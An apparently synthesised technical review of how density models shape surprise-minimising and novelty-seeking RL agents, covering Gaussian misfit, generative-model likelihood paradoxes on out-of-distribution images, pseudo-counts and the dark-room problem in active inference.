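A Gaussian has a single peak, so it poorly describes an agent that alternates between two different views. Suppose every pixel is near 0 in one view and near 1 in the other, with noise of 0.01 in both. Each view is almost perfectly predictable, but a single Gaussian fitted to both has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The average reward is then 0.19 per pixel, compared with 4.11 for an agent that stays with either view. Over 1,600 pixels, alternating reduces the reward by about 6,260 nats per step.

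Alternating between the two views should add only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of surprise for the whole picture. A mixture model with two Gaussians, one for each view, gives each view a probability of one half and then predicts the pixels as well as if the agent had never moved. Nearly all of the 6,260 nats therefore come from how badly one Gaussian fits the agent's experience, not from randomness in the world.

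A single-mode model thus rewards staying still even in a world without noise. A robot that moved between a charging dock and a workbench would lose a lot of reward, however regular its routine. The model also gives its highest score to a view the agent has never seen. After the agent has alternated between two views for a while, a uniformly grey image at 0.5 would earn 0.69 per pixel, more than either familiar view.

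Mixtures help fully only if they apply to the picture as a whole. If each pixel has its own two-part mixture, the model adds ln 2 nats of surprisal for every pixel, because it treats the pixels as independent although they all change together. The total is 1,109 nats, which is lower than with single Gaussians but still far above the true surprisal.

The same limitation distorts the behaviour of agents that seek surprise. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) uses a Gaussian model with the sign of the reward reversed. Under such a model, average surprise depends only on the variance. For a quantity between 0 and 1, the variance is highest when the agent spends half its time at each extreme. This gives an average reward 0.55 nats higher per dimension than visiting every value equally often, which has the highest possible entropy. A novelty-seeking agent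 with this model could therefore learn to move back and forth between two corners of a room without exploring the middle.

The single Gaussian has the advantage of adding few inputs to the policy, since a mean and a variance for each dimension describe the whole model. A mixture has no equally short exact summary, because two histories with the same means and variances may need different mixtures.

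### How much experience the model remembers

A Gaussian model can learn from each new observation without storing the old ones. If it has a mean m and a variance v after n values, the updates for a new value x are

m′ = (n m + x) ÷ (n + 1)

v′ = [n (v + m²) + x²] ÷ (n + 1) − m′²

The variance update printed in Berseth and colleagues' appendix has x where it should have x². The two are equal for pixels that are exactly 0 or 1, but not for shades of grey. Under the printed rule, a pixel that stays at 0.5 would have a variance of 0.25, the same as one that is black half the time and white the other half. An agent would then prefer a black or white wall to a grey one. The error is probably only in the paper, since the printed rule gives a negative variance to any reading that stays below 0 or above 1.

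The designer also chooses how often to empty the model. As in the shelter example, a model that is never emptied favours the agent's old home for a long time, while emptying it each episode removes that advantage.

Fickinger and colleagues tested an even shorter memory in a gridworld with lights that changed colour at random and a switch that stopped them. In their training game, two policies take turns controlling the agent, one trained to raise surprise and the other to lower it. The agent used the switch about as often as a SMiRL agent did when the model kept its data for the whole episode, and more often when the researchers emptied the model after every round of one turn per policy.

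They suggest that the long memory gave the agent a reason to return to familiar places. With a short memory, no place is familiar from earlier rounds, so making the present surroundings predictable becomes more attractive by comparison. This explanation fits the theory, but the experiment measured only how often the agent used the switch, not where it went. The comparison with SMiRL is also uneven, because the surprise-seeking policy may turn the lights back on and give the other policy more chances to stop them. The difference between the two versions of the game is better evidence, because they had the same opposing policies but different memories.

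In their Atari and Doom experiments, Fickinger and colleagues emptied the model whenever the agent lost a life. This makes dying less attractive, because the starting view is then no more familiar than any other.

A very short memory can make noise seem more surprising than it is. A Gaussian fitted to only five values usually underestimates the true spread, so the squared-deviation term for the next value averages 1.5 nats, compared with 0.5 for a well-fitted model. The smaller σ offsets only about a quarter of that increase. With 100 values, the squared-deviation term averages 0.52 nats. A pixel that never changes avoids this penalty, so frequent memory resets further favour still places.

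### Pixels, resolution and lighting

The reward is summed over pixels, so an object's effect on it is proportional to the object's size on the screen. Suppose an enemy covers four pixels and makes each one switch between 0 and 1, where otherwise σ would be 0.01. This lowers the reward by 16 nats per step. Moving background leaves might raise σ from 0.01 to only 0.1, but if they cover 200 pixels, they lower the reward by 460 nats per step. The agent would have a much stronger reason to turn away from the leaves than from the enemy.

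Stacking frames has a similar effect. If the four frames in Fickinger and colleagues' model are consecutive, each change appears in all four as time passes, and a model that treats the frames as independent will count it four times.

Independent Gaussians also overestimate the surprise of changes that affect many pixels at once. For example, passing clouds might make a whole room brighter or darker, so that all 1,600 pixels rise and fall together with a σ of 0.1, on top of separate noise of 0.01 in each pixel. Under an independent model, the average surprise is about 3,690 nats higher than in steady light, almost the same as if every pixel were showing its own static. Under a Gaussian model that included the correlations between pixels, it would be only about 6 nats higher, because a single number, the brightness, explains nearly all of the variation. Turning the camera also changes most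 of the picture at once, so an agent with an independent model has a reason to keep looking in one direction.

Shrinking the image before fitting the model can reverse which states the agent prefers. Berseth and colleagues and Fickinger and colleagues both shrank game images. Averaging each four-by-four block into one pixel cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to a quarter, while large objects that change as a whole keep their full contrast.

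In this example, an 80 by 80 pixel camera views two rooms, and the density model has a variance floor of 0.05. The first room has faint static, with independent noise of 0.1 in every pixel. The second has noise of only 0.01, but a 32 by 32 pixel panel in it flashes between black and white at random. The table gives the average reward per step.

| Room | Full picture, 6,400 pixels | Shrunken picture, 400 pixels |
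|---|---|---|
| Faint static | 11,537 | 1,148 |
| Flashing panel | 16,195 | 1,018 |

Shrinking the picture changes the agent's preference, even though the world and the reward formula stay the same. At full size, the agent prefers the flashing panel, because the static affects more pixels. After shrinking, the static falls below the floor and almost disappears, so the agent prefers the room with the static.

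### Features that leave something out

Designers can also apply the density model to a short list of numbers that describes the picture. Berseth and colleagues tried this with a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses each picture into the numbers, and the decoder reconstructs an approximation of the picture from them. The researchers calculated the agent's reward from a Gaussian fitted to these numbers, and they kept training the encoder while the agent learned.

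Berseth and colleagues report that the learned features improved SMiRL's results, but they show this in learning curves and don't give a number for the gain. They also say in their discussion that the choice of representation strongly influences what the agent learns to do.

If the encoder's features are the same whether or not an enemy is in view, the density model gives both situations the same probability, so the reward gives the agent no incentive to avoid the enemy, stop it or hide from it. The encoder can easily leave out small objects, because it learns to reconstruct the image with as little error as possible. Leaving out an enemy that changes four pixels by 1 adds 4 to the squared error, while leaving out a brightness change of 0.1 across 1,600 pixels adds 16. An encoder with room for only one of them gets a lower error by recording the brightness change.

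The same process can be useful when the encoder drops television static, because the agent then has one less reason to look away from the screen and may stay in a room where it has something to learn. But reconstruction error only measures how much of the picture changes, so the encoder won't reliably drop the noise and keep the enemy.

Features that keep changing during training can also change the reward when nothing in the world has changed. If the encoder's outputs all become half as large, every σ halves too, and the Gaussian reward rises by 0.69 nats per feature. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025), which uses a novelty reward based on distances between states, avoids this by keeping its feature extractor fixed, so the distance between two given states stays the same throughout training and the reward is more stable.

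Designers can also choose the features by hand. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to explore by aiming for states with a low estimated density. They estimated the density of its horizontal velocity alone when they wanted it to learn to walk at different speeds, and of its orientation alone when they wanted it to learn to tilt its body.

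In the walking experiments, Hu and colleagues also discarded states in which the robot leaned by more than 21.5 degrees, because a falling robot can move very fast and those speeds would otherwise have counted as rare and valuable. With five random starts, the method had the best average on the walking tasks and the widest range of behaviour on both sets of tasks. It did worse than the alternatives at small tilts, which they attribute to its preference for rarely visited states. The features worked because their designers already knew which kind of variety they wanted.

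### Nearest neighbours, kernels and neural networks

More flexible estimators avoid some of these problems. Aubret and colleagues note that maximising entropy directly requires an accurate density model, and that other methods avoid learning one. A common approach measures the distance ρ from each observation to its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored ones. A large distance means that the region is sparsely visited. *SUN* (2026), which uses this method to measure how widely agents have explored, gives the entropy estimate as

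H ≈ ψ(n) − ψ(k) + ln c + (d ÷ n) Σ ln ρ

where n is the number of observations, d is the number of dimensions, c is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm for large numbers.

This estimate does not assume a single peak. If an agent alternates between two equally noisy views and has stored many examples of each, each observation's nearest neighbours come from the same view as the observation itself. Alternating then adds about ln 2 to the estimate, as it does with a good mixture model.

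*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) turns the estimate into a novelty reward based on ln ρ, leaving out the factor d. Ten times as much noise in all 1,600 dimensions makes every distance ten times longer, which adds 2.3 to ln ρ but 3,684 to the full entropy estimate. The simplified reward is therefore much easier to combine with a task score.

Nearest-neighbour estimates fail when observations repeat exactly. If more than k stored observations are identical, the distance to the kth nearest neighbour is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. A surprise-minimising agent reverses the sign, so its reward would be infinite, and the method needs a floor as the Gaussian does. *SUN* addresses a related difficulty in a simulated lunar lander, where two sensors report only whether each leg is touching the ground. The paper splits the data into groups that share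 the same discrete values, then adds the entropy of the groups to the average entropy within them.

Dividing the space into bins and counting visits avoids infinite values, but ignores differences between states in the same bin. *SUN* illustrates this with two distributions that occupy the same nine bins. Both have a binned entropy of ln 9, but their nearest-neighbour estimates differ by more than 3 nats. For a surprise-minimising agent, wide bins would have much the same effect as a high variance floor, since noise that stays within one bin would not increase its measured surprise.

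A kernel density estimate places a small Gaussian bump on every stored observation and averages the bumps. It can represent several modes, and the width of the bumps acts as a variance floor. But it has to compare each new observation with all the stored ones, so the total work grows with the square of the number of observations.

Hu and colleagues cite this drawback as a reason for using a normalizing flow instead, a neural network that turns a simple distribution into a complicated one through reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, the program can calculate the density at any point. They also preferred the flow to Random Network Distillation and variational autoencoders, which provide only substitutes for a density. However, they warn that density estimators become less accurate as the number of dimensions rises, and their own flow had to model only two or three.

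These are arguments about computation and accuracy, and no controlled experiment appears to have compared nearest-neighbour, kernel and neural estimators while keeping the agent, the world and the sign of the reward the same. For surprise-minimising agents, the available comparisons are mostly between Gaussian and discrete models. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* suggests that more accurate density estimates could improve its agent. Greater accuracy would remove the artificial penalty for moving between two quiet rooms, but the agent would still earn the highest reward by staying in the quieter one.

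## Do large generative models rate simple images as familiar even when they are new?

A designer could replace the simple per-pixel models with a large neural network that has learned what whole pictures look like. In tests on images, these networks often assign lower surprise to plain pictures of an unfamiliar kind than to the pictures they were trained on. If an agent's reward came from such a network, a blank wall could count as familiar on the first visit.

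### House numbers and photographs

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns the probability distribution of a collection of images and can produce new ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether these models can recognise images unlike their training data. Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow. They trained one copy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured its surprise on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They trained another on FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes, and tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The table gives the average surprise in bits per pixel value.

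| Training collection | New images from the same collection | Images from the other collection |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Clothes (FashionMNIST) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. The average house-number image was therefore about 3,300 bits less surprising than a new photograph of the kind the model had learned. Images of a single colour had the lowest surprise, at 0.59 bits per value.

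The whole distribution of house numbers was shifted towards higher likelihood, so the result was not due to a few odd images. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with two other types of model, a PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and a variational autoencoder. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference, and stopping training early wouldn't have helped, since the gap was present throughout training. The effect didn't occur in reverse, as a Glow model trained on house numbers correctly gave photographs a lower likelihood.

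### Why a well-fitted model can do this

As with an agent's observations, average surprise here is entropy plus misfit. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on images of house numbers, its average surprise on new ones was 2.06 bits per value, so their entropy can't be higher than that. The model trained on photographs had a misfit of at least 0.33 bits on these images because it had never seen a house number. But average surprise on photographs was 3.46 bits even under a model fitted to them. If the fitted models are close to the true entropies, the photographs have about 1.4 bits more entropy than the house numbers, which is far more than the misfit adds.

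Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on the same decomposition, which they credit to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.) If P is the training collection and Q is the other one, then

surprise of Q − surprise of P = H(Q) − H(P) + misfit on Q − misfit on P

Even if the model fits P perfectly, the result is negative when P's entropy exceeds Q's by more than the misfit on Q. To test this, Kim and Yoon added random noise to the house numbers, which raised their entropy. Once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, the likelihoods separated the two collections almost perfectly.

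Nalisnick and colleagues had proposed a different explanation, based on variance. The house-number images have about the same average colours as the photographs but vary less around them, which places them near the middle of the model's distribution. Making images greyer raised their likelihood, which supports this explanation.

A similar noise experiment by Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, counts against the variance explanation. Adding noise raised the pixel variance of the house numbers only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below the photographs' 0.06262, yet the house numbers became more surprising than the photographs. The paper gives the variance of the noise as 0.0064, but the tiny change in pixel variance shows that this must be the standard deviation. That is about 1.6 steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale. Noise of that size has an entropy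 of about 2.8 bits per value, and no model's average surprise on the noisy pictures could be lower than that. Noise that most people wouldn't notice therefore affected the likelihood more than the difference in subject between the two collections did.

### Surprise and file size

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) studied this dependence on complexity directly in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*. They averaged pictures of pure random noise over larger and larger blocks, then enlarged the results back to the original size. With blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, each picture became a single flat colour. The likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose steadily as the blocks grew, although none of the pictures resembled the training data.

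They then measured complexity by how small a file a lossless compressor could make from each image. Across twelve collections, the correlation between file size and likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. Their corrected score subtracts the file size from the surprise:

S = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Here p(x) is the model's probability for the image and L(x) is the size of the compressed file, both converted to bits per pixel value. A compressor works on images of any kind, so L is roughly the surprise of a general-purpose model. Suppose a photograph has a surprise of 3.4 bits and compresses to 4.5, while a flat wall has a surprise of 0.6 and compresses to 0.1. The scores are −1.1 and 0.5, so the wall now counts as the more novel image.

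The table shows how well the surprise and the corrected score identified unfamiliar images for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Each number is the chance that a random image from the listed collection scores as more novel than a random training image. Guessing would give 0.5, and a number near 0 means the training image almost always scores as more novel.

| Unfamiliar images | Surprise alone | Corrected score |
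|---|---|---|
| Constant colours | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.001 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.863 |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The correction depends on the compressor, which is FLIF in these results. With PNG, the figure for house numbers falls from 0.950 to 0.787, although two other tables in the paper's appendix label the 0.950 as a PNG result. When Serrà and colleagues trained Glow on clothes and used JPEG2000, the score separated digits from clothes no better than chance, at 0.493, compared with 0.997 for FLIF.

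### The densest picture is one the model almost never produces

A model can give its highest probability to an outcome that hardly ever occurs. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten. The single most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts. Any particular sequence with exactly ten tails is 3.5 billion times less likely, but there are 17 trillion such sequences, and together they account for 13% of attempts.

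*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the same thing happens with images. It uses the example of a Gaussian distribution centred on a uniformly grey picture. With 3,072 independent values, each with a standard deviation of 1, the grey picture has the highest density, e¹⁵³⁶ times that of a typical sample. But samples lie about √3,072, or 55, away from it, and this distance varies by only about 0.7. The samples look like static, and in practice none will ever look grey.

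The samples come from the typical set, which contains the outcomes whose surprise is close to the distribution's average. This would explain why a model trained on photographs never produces house numbers despite giving them high likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues turned the idea into a test with three steps:

1. Calculate the model's average surprise on its training data.
2. Measure how far the average surprise of small batches of held-out images strays from that value, and set a threshold that about 1% of these batches exceed.
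3. Flag a new batch if its average surprise is further away than the threshold, whether it is too high or too low.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of house-number batches when each batch had two images, and all of them when each had ten. (Serrà and colleagues list the 42% in a table of the ranking measure used above, as 0.420, but the two numbers aren't comparable.)

An agent receives one observation at a time, so a test for single images would be more useful. Serrà and colleagues tried ranking single images by how far their likelihood was from the average. This raised the figure for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.845 but lowered the figure for celebrity faces from 0.621 to 0.458.

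The typicality test can't detect unfamiliar images whose likelihoods are similar to those of the training images. For example, when Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR photographs overlapped so closely with those of the faces that even testing large batches didn't help. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes typicality tests, complexity corrections and similar remedies more generally for reducing the model's output to one or a few numbers.

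### Changing the prior

Glow turns each image into a list of numbers that should look like a sample from a simple distribution, called the prior. The prior is usually a single Gaussian, which may be a poor fit for a collection with several distinct kinds of image. In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) used a prior with a separate peak for each kind. They trained models on only the trousers and sneakers in FashionMNIST and placed the two peaks far apart.

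Glow's surprise on handwritten digits was 1,372 with one peak and 2,680 with two, and the two-peak model correctly rated the digits as less likely than the clothes. Simpler training data alone doesn't explain the improvement, because single-peak models trained on only trousers or only sneakers had a surprise of 1,792 and 1,595 on the digits, respectively.

The method needed labels or a clustering program to sort the training images first, and it had a limited effect on Glow with photographs and house numbers. One possible reason is that the prior supplies only part of the likelihood. The other part, the volume term, measures how much the network stretches the space around an image. Lu and colleagues found that Glow's ranking of CIFAR-10 photographs correlated at 0.998 with the volume term but only 0.59 with the prior's term.

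### Diffusion models and the evidence since 2025

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images at many noise levels, and its errors across all levels give an estimate of an image's surprise. Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, trained one on images of clothes and tested it on handwritten digits. The errors were smaller for the digits at low noise levels, because faint noise is easier to identify on a plain picture, but smaller for the clothes at high noise levels. Goodier and Campbell therefore compared the errors at low noise levels with the errors over all levels, which raised the detection score from 0.784 to 1.000.

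With photographs and house numbers, the figure was already 0.941 without the correction and rose to 0.964 with it. The 0.941 is hard to reconcile with the paper's plot, where house numbers have lower average errors than photographs at every noise level. If the calculation treated low error as a sign that an image was unfamiliar, the usual measure would be 1 − 0.941, or 0.059, close to the 0.083 that Serrà and colleagues found for Glow.

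Newer work still finds this bias. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reproduces the house-number result with Glow. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports the same problem in recordings of brain activity, where smoothing a signal raised its likelihood and completely flat channels also scored highly.

In the broadest test, Lu and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 photographs by their estimated density under several kinds of network. The rankings correlated with simplicity, measured by JPEG file size, at 0.58 to 0.90 for a diffusion model, two models that predict pixels in sequence (PixelCNN++ and iGPT) and an image-recognition network called I-JEPA. Another recognition network, DINOv2, followed this pattern on larger photographs but not on the CIFAR-10 ones, which had to be enlarged for it.

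A ranking within one collection isn't necessarily an error, since plain photographs may really be more probable than cluttered ones. Lu and colleagues got more revealing results by training models on a single, very cluttered photograph. These models' rankings of the test photographs correlated with the original ranking at 0.94 to 0.96 for iGPT and 0.84 to 0.89 for Glow, but only 0.13 for PixelCNN++. At least two kinds of model can therefore favour plain pictures without having trained on any. Glow showed some of this preference even before training, while iGPT showed almost none. Lu and colleagues say the cause is still unknown.

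They also conclude that correcting for file size does not remove the preference for simplicity. This may be a mistake, because they define JPEG complexity as the negative of the file size and label their corrected score "Glow+JPEG complexity". If they added JPEG complexity with that sign, they strengthened the bias instead of correcting it.

Kim and Yoon's own remedy adds noise to every test image. A separate, pretrained network measures how much the image differs from a stored set of training images, and images that differ more get more noise. The remedy worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave Glow only the noise. The pretrained network therefore distinguished new images from familiar ones, while Glow's likelihood mostly reflected the amount of noise.

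### What this implies for agents

These experiments used fixed collections of images, so the consequences for agents are inferences. They depend on the sign of the reward.

A surprise-minimising agent would have a reason to seek plain views it has never seen. If its density model were the Glow model trained on photographs, turning from a scene like those photographs to a wall of one colour would lower the surprise from 3.46 to 0.59 bits per value, raising the reward by about 8,800 bits on the first step. A large generative model could therefore remove the initial penalty that simpler density models give for entering a new room, making it easier for the agent to learn to hide.

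The same concern applies to language models rewarded for their own confidence. Lu and colleagues remark that high-likelihood text can be repetitive or nearly meaningless, so this reward might encourage such text. Their experiments on images don't test this.

A novelty-seeking agent rewarded for surprise would undervalue plain new places and overvalue textured ones. It might ignore an unexplored white corridor and keep walking over gravel, where each step gives it another detailed image. Unlike a noisy TV, the gravel can stay surprising without changing at random. A model that keeps training could memorise one patch, but the agent can always move to the next.

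Using the corrected score S as the reward would make the white corridor more attractive to a novelty-seeking agent, but the agent would still get stuck watching static. Both a fully trained model and a good compressor need about 8 bits for each random 8-bit value, so S settles near zero for static. In places with learnable structure, the model eventually needs fewer bits than the compressor, and S becomes negative. Static therefore gives the highest reward once the agent has learned everything else.

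Rewarding a surprise-minimising agent for typical surprise would penalise the blank wall at first, because the wall produces unusually little surprise. But if the agent updates its model and the average surprise from recent experience, the wall becomes typical after the agent has stayed there long enough.

### Do visit counts avoid the bias?

The pseudo-counts introduced by Bellemare and colleagues also come from a density model, but they depend on how its probabilities change, not on how high they are. If the model behaved like a table of counts, an image seen N times in n steps would have probability p = N/n, and one more sighting would raise this to p′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for N gives

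N = p(1 − p′) ÷ (p′ − p)

For whole pictures both probabilities are tiny, so N is very close to 1 ÷ (p′/p − 1). If a picture's simplicity multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, the factor cancels. For example, if training on a picture once more lowers its surprise by 1 bit, p′/p is 2 and the pseudo-count is 1, whether the picture is of a wall with a total surprise of 1,800 bits or is a photograph with 10,600.

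The bias could still return if the model learns less from plain pictures. Suppose training on a new white wall lowers its surprisal by only 0.01 bits, because the model already predicts flat colour well. The pseudo-count is then about 144 on the first visit, and Bellemare and colleagues' bonus is 0.004 instead of 0.05.

How the model learns therefore matters as much as how well it fits. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) requires the model to be "learning-positive", which means that training on an image never lowers that image's probability. If the probability fell, the formula would give a negative count. The model must also learn more slowly over time, as a table of counts does, with each new sighting changing the probabilities less than the one before.

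Another option is to count features instead of whole pictures. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a method by Martin and colleagues that calculates pseudo-counts from a density model of features. If the features leave out fine texture, the agent would no longer earn a bonus for each new arrangement of stones in gravel, but aliasing could still reduce its bonus for a new white corridor.

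## Does a fixed preference over observations keep an agent out of the dark room?

The density models described so far learn from data, either the agent's own history or a collection of pictures. A designer could instead write the density by hand, giving high probability to the observations the agent should seek, and never update it. A dark room would then stay surprising however long the agent sat in it. This idea comes from a dispute over whether surprise minimisation can explain animal behaviour.

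### The objection and Friston's reply

Organisms can't usually calculate their surprise directly, so under Friston's free-energy principle they minimise free energy, a quantity that is never lower than the surprise. The obvious objection is that a surprise minimiser should find a dark corner and stay there, but animals play and explore. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, which they write as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

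Thornton, the information theorist, presents the dark-room problem as a dilemma. If surprise depends only on how often each sensation occurs, the theory predicts that animals will head for the nearest dark room. If the animal can have any model of the world, some model will make its actual behaviour unsurprising, but then the theory seems true by definition.

Friston replies that surprise always depends on the organism's model. He distinguishes the entropy of the sensations, H(s), from their average surprise under a model m, H(s|m). In a dark room the entropy is close to zero, but the average surprise is high for a creature whose model predicts light and food. On this account, cave-dwelling animals find the dark unsurprising. Friston accepts that his argument is a tautology, in that dark-room agents can exist only if they can survive in dark rooms, and he compares it to the tautology in natural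 selection.

In *The Problems with Prediction*, Sims separates the objection into three concerns. The "negative problem" is why surprise minimisers don't avoid stimulation altogether. The "positive problem" is how minimising surprise could produce play and exploration. The "problem of triviality" is whether the theory still has any content once it can explain everything. Friston's reply answers the negative problem only if something keeps the organism's model from adapting to the dark.

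### Fixed and self-fitted densities

Suppose an agent can stay in a lit room, where it always observes "light", or a dark room, where it always observes "dark". One designer fixes the probabilities used to calculate surprise at 0.9 for light and 0.1 for dark. Another estimates them from the agent's own history, as SMiRL does, starting with one imaginary observation of each. The table gives the total surprise over 100 steps, in bits.

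| Time spent | Fixed density | Self-fitted density |
|---|---|---|
| All in the lit room | 15 | 6.7 |
| All in the dark room | 332 | 6.7 |
| Half in each room | 174 | 103 |

Under the fixed density, the dark room has a surprise of 3.32 bits at every step, so the agent has a lasting reason to leave. Both rooms are equally good under the self-fitted density, as long as the agent stays in one of them. After 100 steps in the dark, another dark step has a surprise of only 0.01 bits, while a step into the light has 6.7 bits. These figures would be reversed if the agent had spent those 100 steps in the light. An agent with a self-fitted density therefore comes to prefer whatever it has been doing.

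Hunger doesn't change this because, as Sun and Firestone (2020) point out in *The Dark Room Problem*, someone lying in a dark room can predict their growing hunger very well. Hunger produces a lasting prediction error only if the agent keeps predicting that it will be fed. Sun and Firestone are criticising predictive processing, a family of theories in which the mind's core aim is to minimise errors in its predictions.

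A fixed density can also fail if the designer doesn't consider how many different observations the preferred room produces. Suppose the lit room shows one of 16 equally likely pictures, and the designer divides the 0.9 equally among them. Each picture then has a probability of about 0.056 and a surprise of 4.15 bits, so the agent prefers the dark room, where the surprise is only 3.32 bits. This happens whenever there are more than nine pictures, even though the designer gave the lit room nine times the probability of the dark one. Assigning the preference to a simpler signal, such as whether the light is on, would avoid the problem.

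### Can a preference explain any behaviour?

The triviality problem has a simple mathematical form. For any reward r(o) on a finite set of observations, we can define a density

p(o) = exp(r(o)) ÷ Σ exp(r(o′))

where the sum runs over all possible observations. Then ln p(o) equals r(o) minus a constant, so in episodes of fixed length the agent that minimises surprise under p also maximises r. For example, a reward of 2.2 for light and 0 for dark gives the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Any behaviour that maximises a reward on observations therefore also minimises surprise under some fixed density.

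This makes a fixed density a convenient way to specify a goal, but it weakens the claim that surprise minimisation explains where goals come from. Ovalle and Lucas note that designers who use one may simply be replacing the work of designing rewards with that of choosing preferred outcomes. Designers often take these preferences from a task reward or expert demonstrations.

Sun and Firestone make a similar complaint about explanations of human behaviour. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't stay in them, we could equally say that people dance because they predict they won't stand still. They compare such explanations to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that "reinforcement" explains nothing if it can account for any activity. Sun and Firestone argue that explanations based on self-prediction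 are likewise either false or trivially true.

They also ask why a thirsty person would drink when they could remove the prediction error by no longer predicting that they will drink. Making the prediction impossible to revise would answer this, but people do go without water during a religious fast or when they learn the water is unsafe.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), answer that organisms have "optimistic predictions", such as expecting enough glucose even during a famine, and hold them with varying confidence, or precision. In a hunger striker, social or political expectations temporarily have higher precision than bodily ones. A made-up example shows how precision could determine whether an agent leaves the dark. Let o be the brightness it senses, m its estimate of the true brightness, and 1 the brightness it expects. The agent minimises

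a(o − m)² + b(m − 1)²

where a is the precision of its senses and b the precision of its expectation. In a lit room, o is 1 and the total can be zero. In a dark room, o is 0 and the lowest possible total is ab ÷ (a + b). If both precisions are 1, the agent is left with an error of 0.5, which it can remove only by finding light. If b is 0.01, the remaining error is about 0.01, so there is little reason to move. If the agent also learns to expect a brightness of 0, the error disappears whatever the precisions are.

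An inaccurate expectation can thus get an agent out of a dark room where an accurate one could keep it. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, reach a related conclusion from an agent-based model. They define the dark room as the state an agent would occupy if it only minimised its weighted prediction errors, and they attribute the paradox mainly to the belief that agents should have accurate world models. Baltieri and Buckley (2017), in *An active inference implementation of phototaxis*, had already shown that an agent could behave adaptively with a simple model that bore little resemblance to its environment. An expectation that is wrong about the present can work as a goal if the agent acts on it before correcting it.

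Van de Cruys and colleagues also reject the charge of triviality. They say the theory predicts how an organism will act and when it will revise its expectations, once a researcher has specified the organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations. This is true of an artificial agent, because its designer can write down its expectations before the experiment. For an animal, the researcher would have to measure the expectations separately from the behaviour they are meant to explain. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, adds that even a mathematically exact description of behaviour would not show that the brain produces that behaviour by the mechanism the theory proposes.

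Sun and Firestone argue in their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), that a prediction counts as optimistic only because the person wants it to come true. Calling predictions optimistic therefore brings back the desires that predictive processing was supposed to replace with predictions. They also imagine a "Homeostatic Room", a dark room with a drip and a thermostat that keep the body in perfect balance. An agent with preferences only about its body would have no reason to leave, but most people would have one.

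Sun and Firestone's other counterexample is a person who predicts that they will drink too much on a night out. If predictions produced the actions that fulfil them, this one would make the person drink more, but people often take precautions instead. An artificial agent can avoid this difficulty by using one distribution to forecast what will happen and another to represent what it prefers, so that a pessimistic forecast doesn't become a goal. This solution is useful to a designer, but it supports their point about the theory, because the second distribution is in effect a desire.

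### Adding a reward for information

Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), offer another reason to leave. An agent that minimises surprise over a long period should accept some surprise now if exploring will help it make better predictions later. They formalise this with expected free energy, which an agent calculates for each sequence of actions it might take. In the version Ovalle and Lucas use, it is, for each future step,

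expected free energy = expected surprise under the preferred density − expected information gain

The information gain is the average KL divergence between the agent's beliefs about the hidden state after and before the observation. The agent favours the actions with the lowest total over its planning period.

The example with 16 pictures shows how much the second term can matter. Suppose one of the 16 hangs permanently in the lit room, and the agent considers each equally likely to be the one there. Seeing the picture would give the agent log₂ 16, or 4 bits, of information. The table compares this case with others in bits, using the same preferred density as before.

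| Choice | Expected surprise | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dark room | 3.32 | 0 | 3.32 |
| Look at an unknown poster | 4.15 | 4 | 0.15 |
| Look at the same poster again | 4.15 | 0 | 4.15 |
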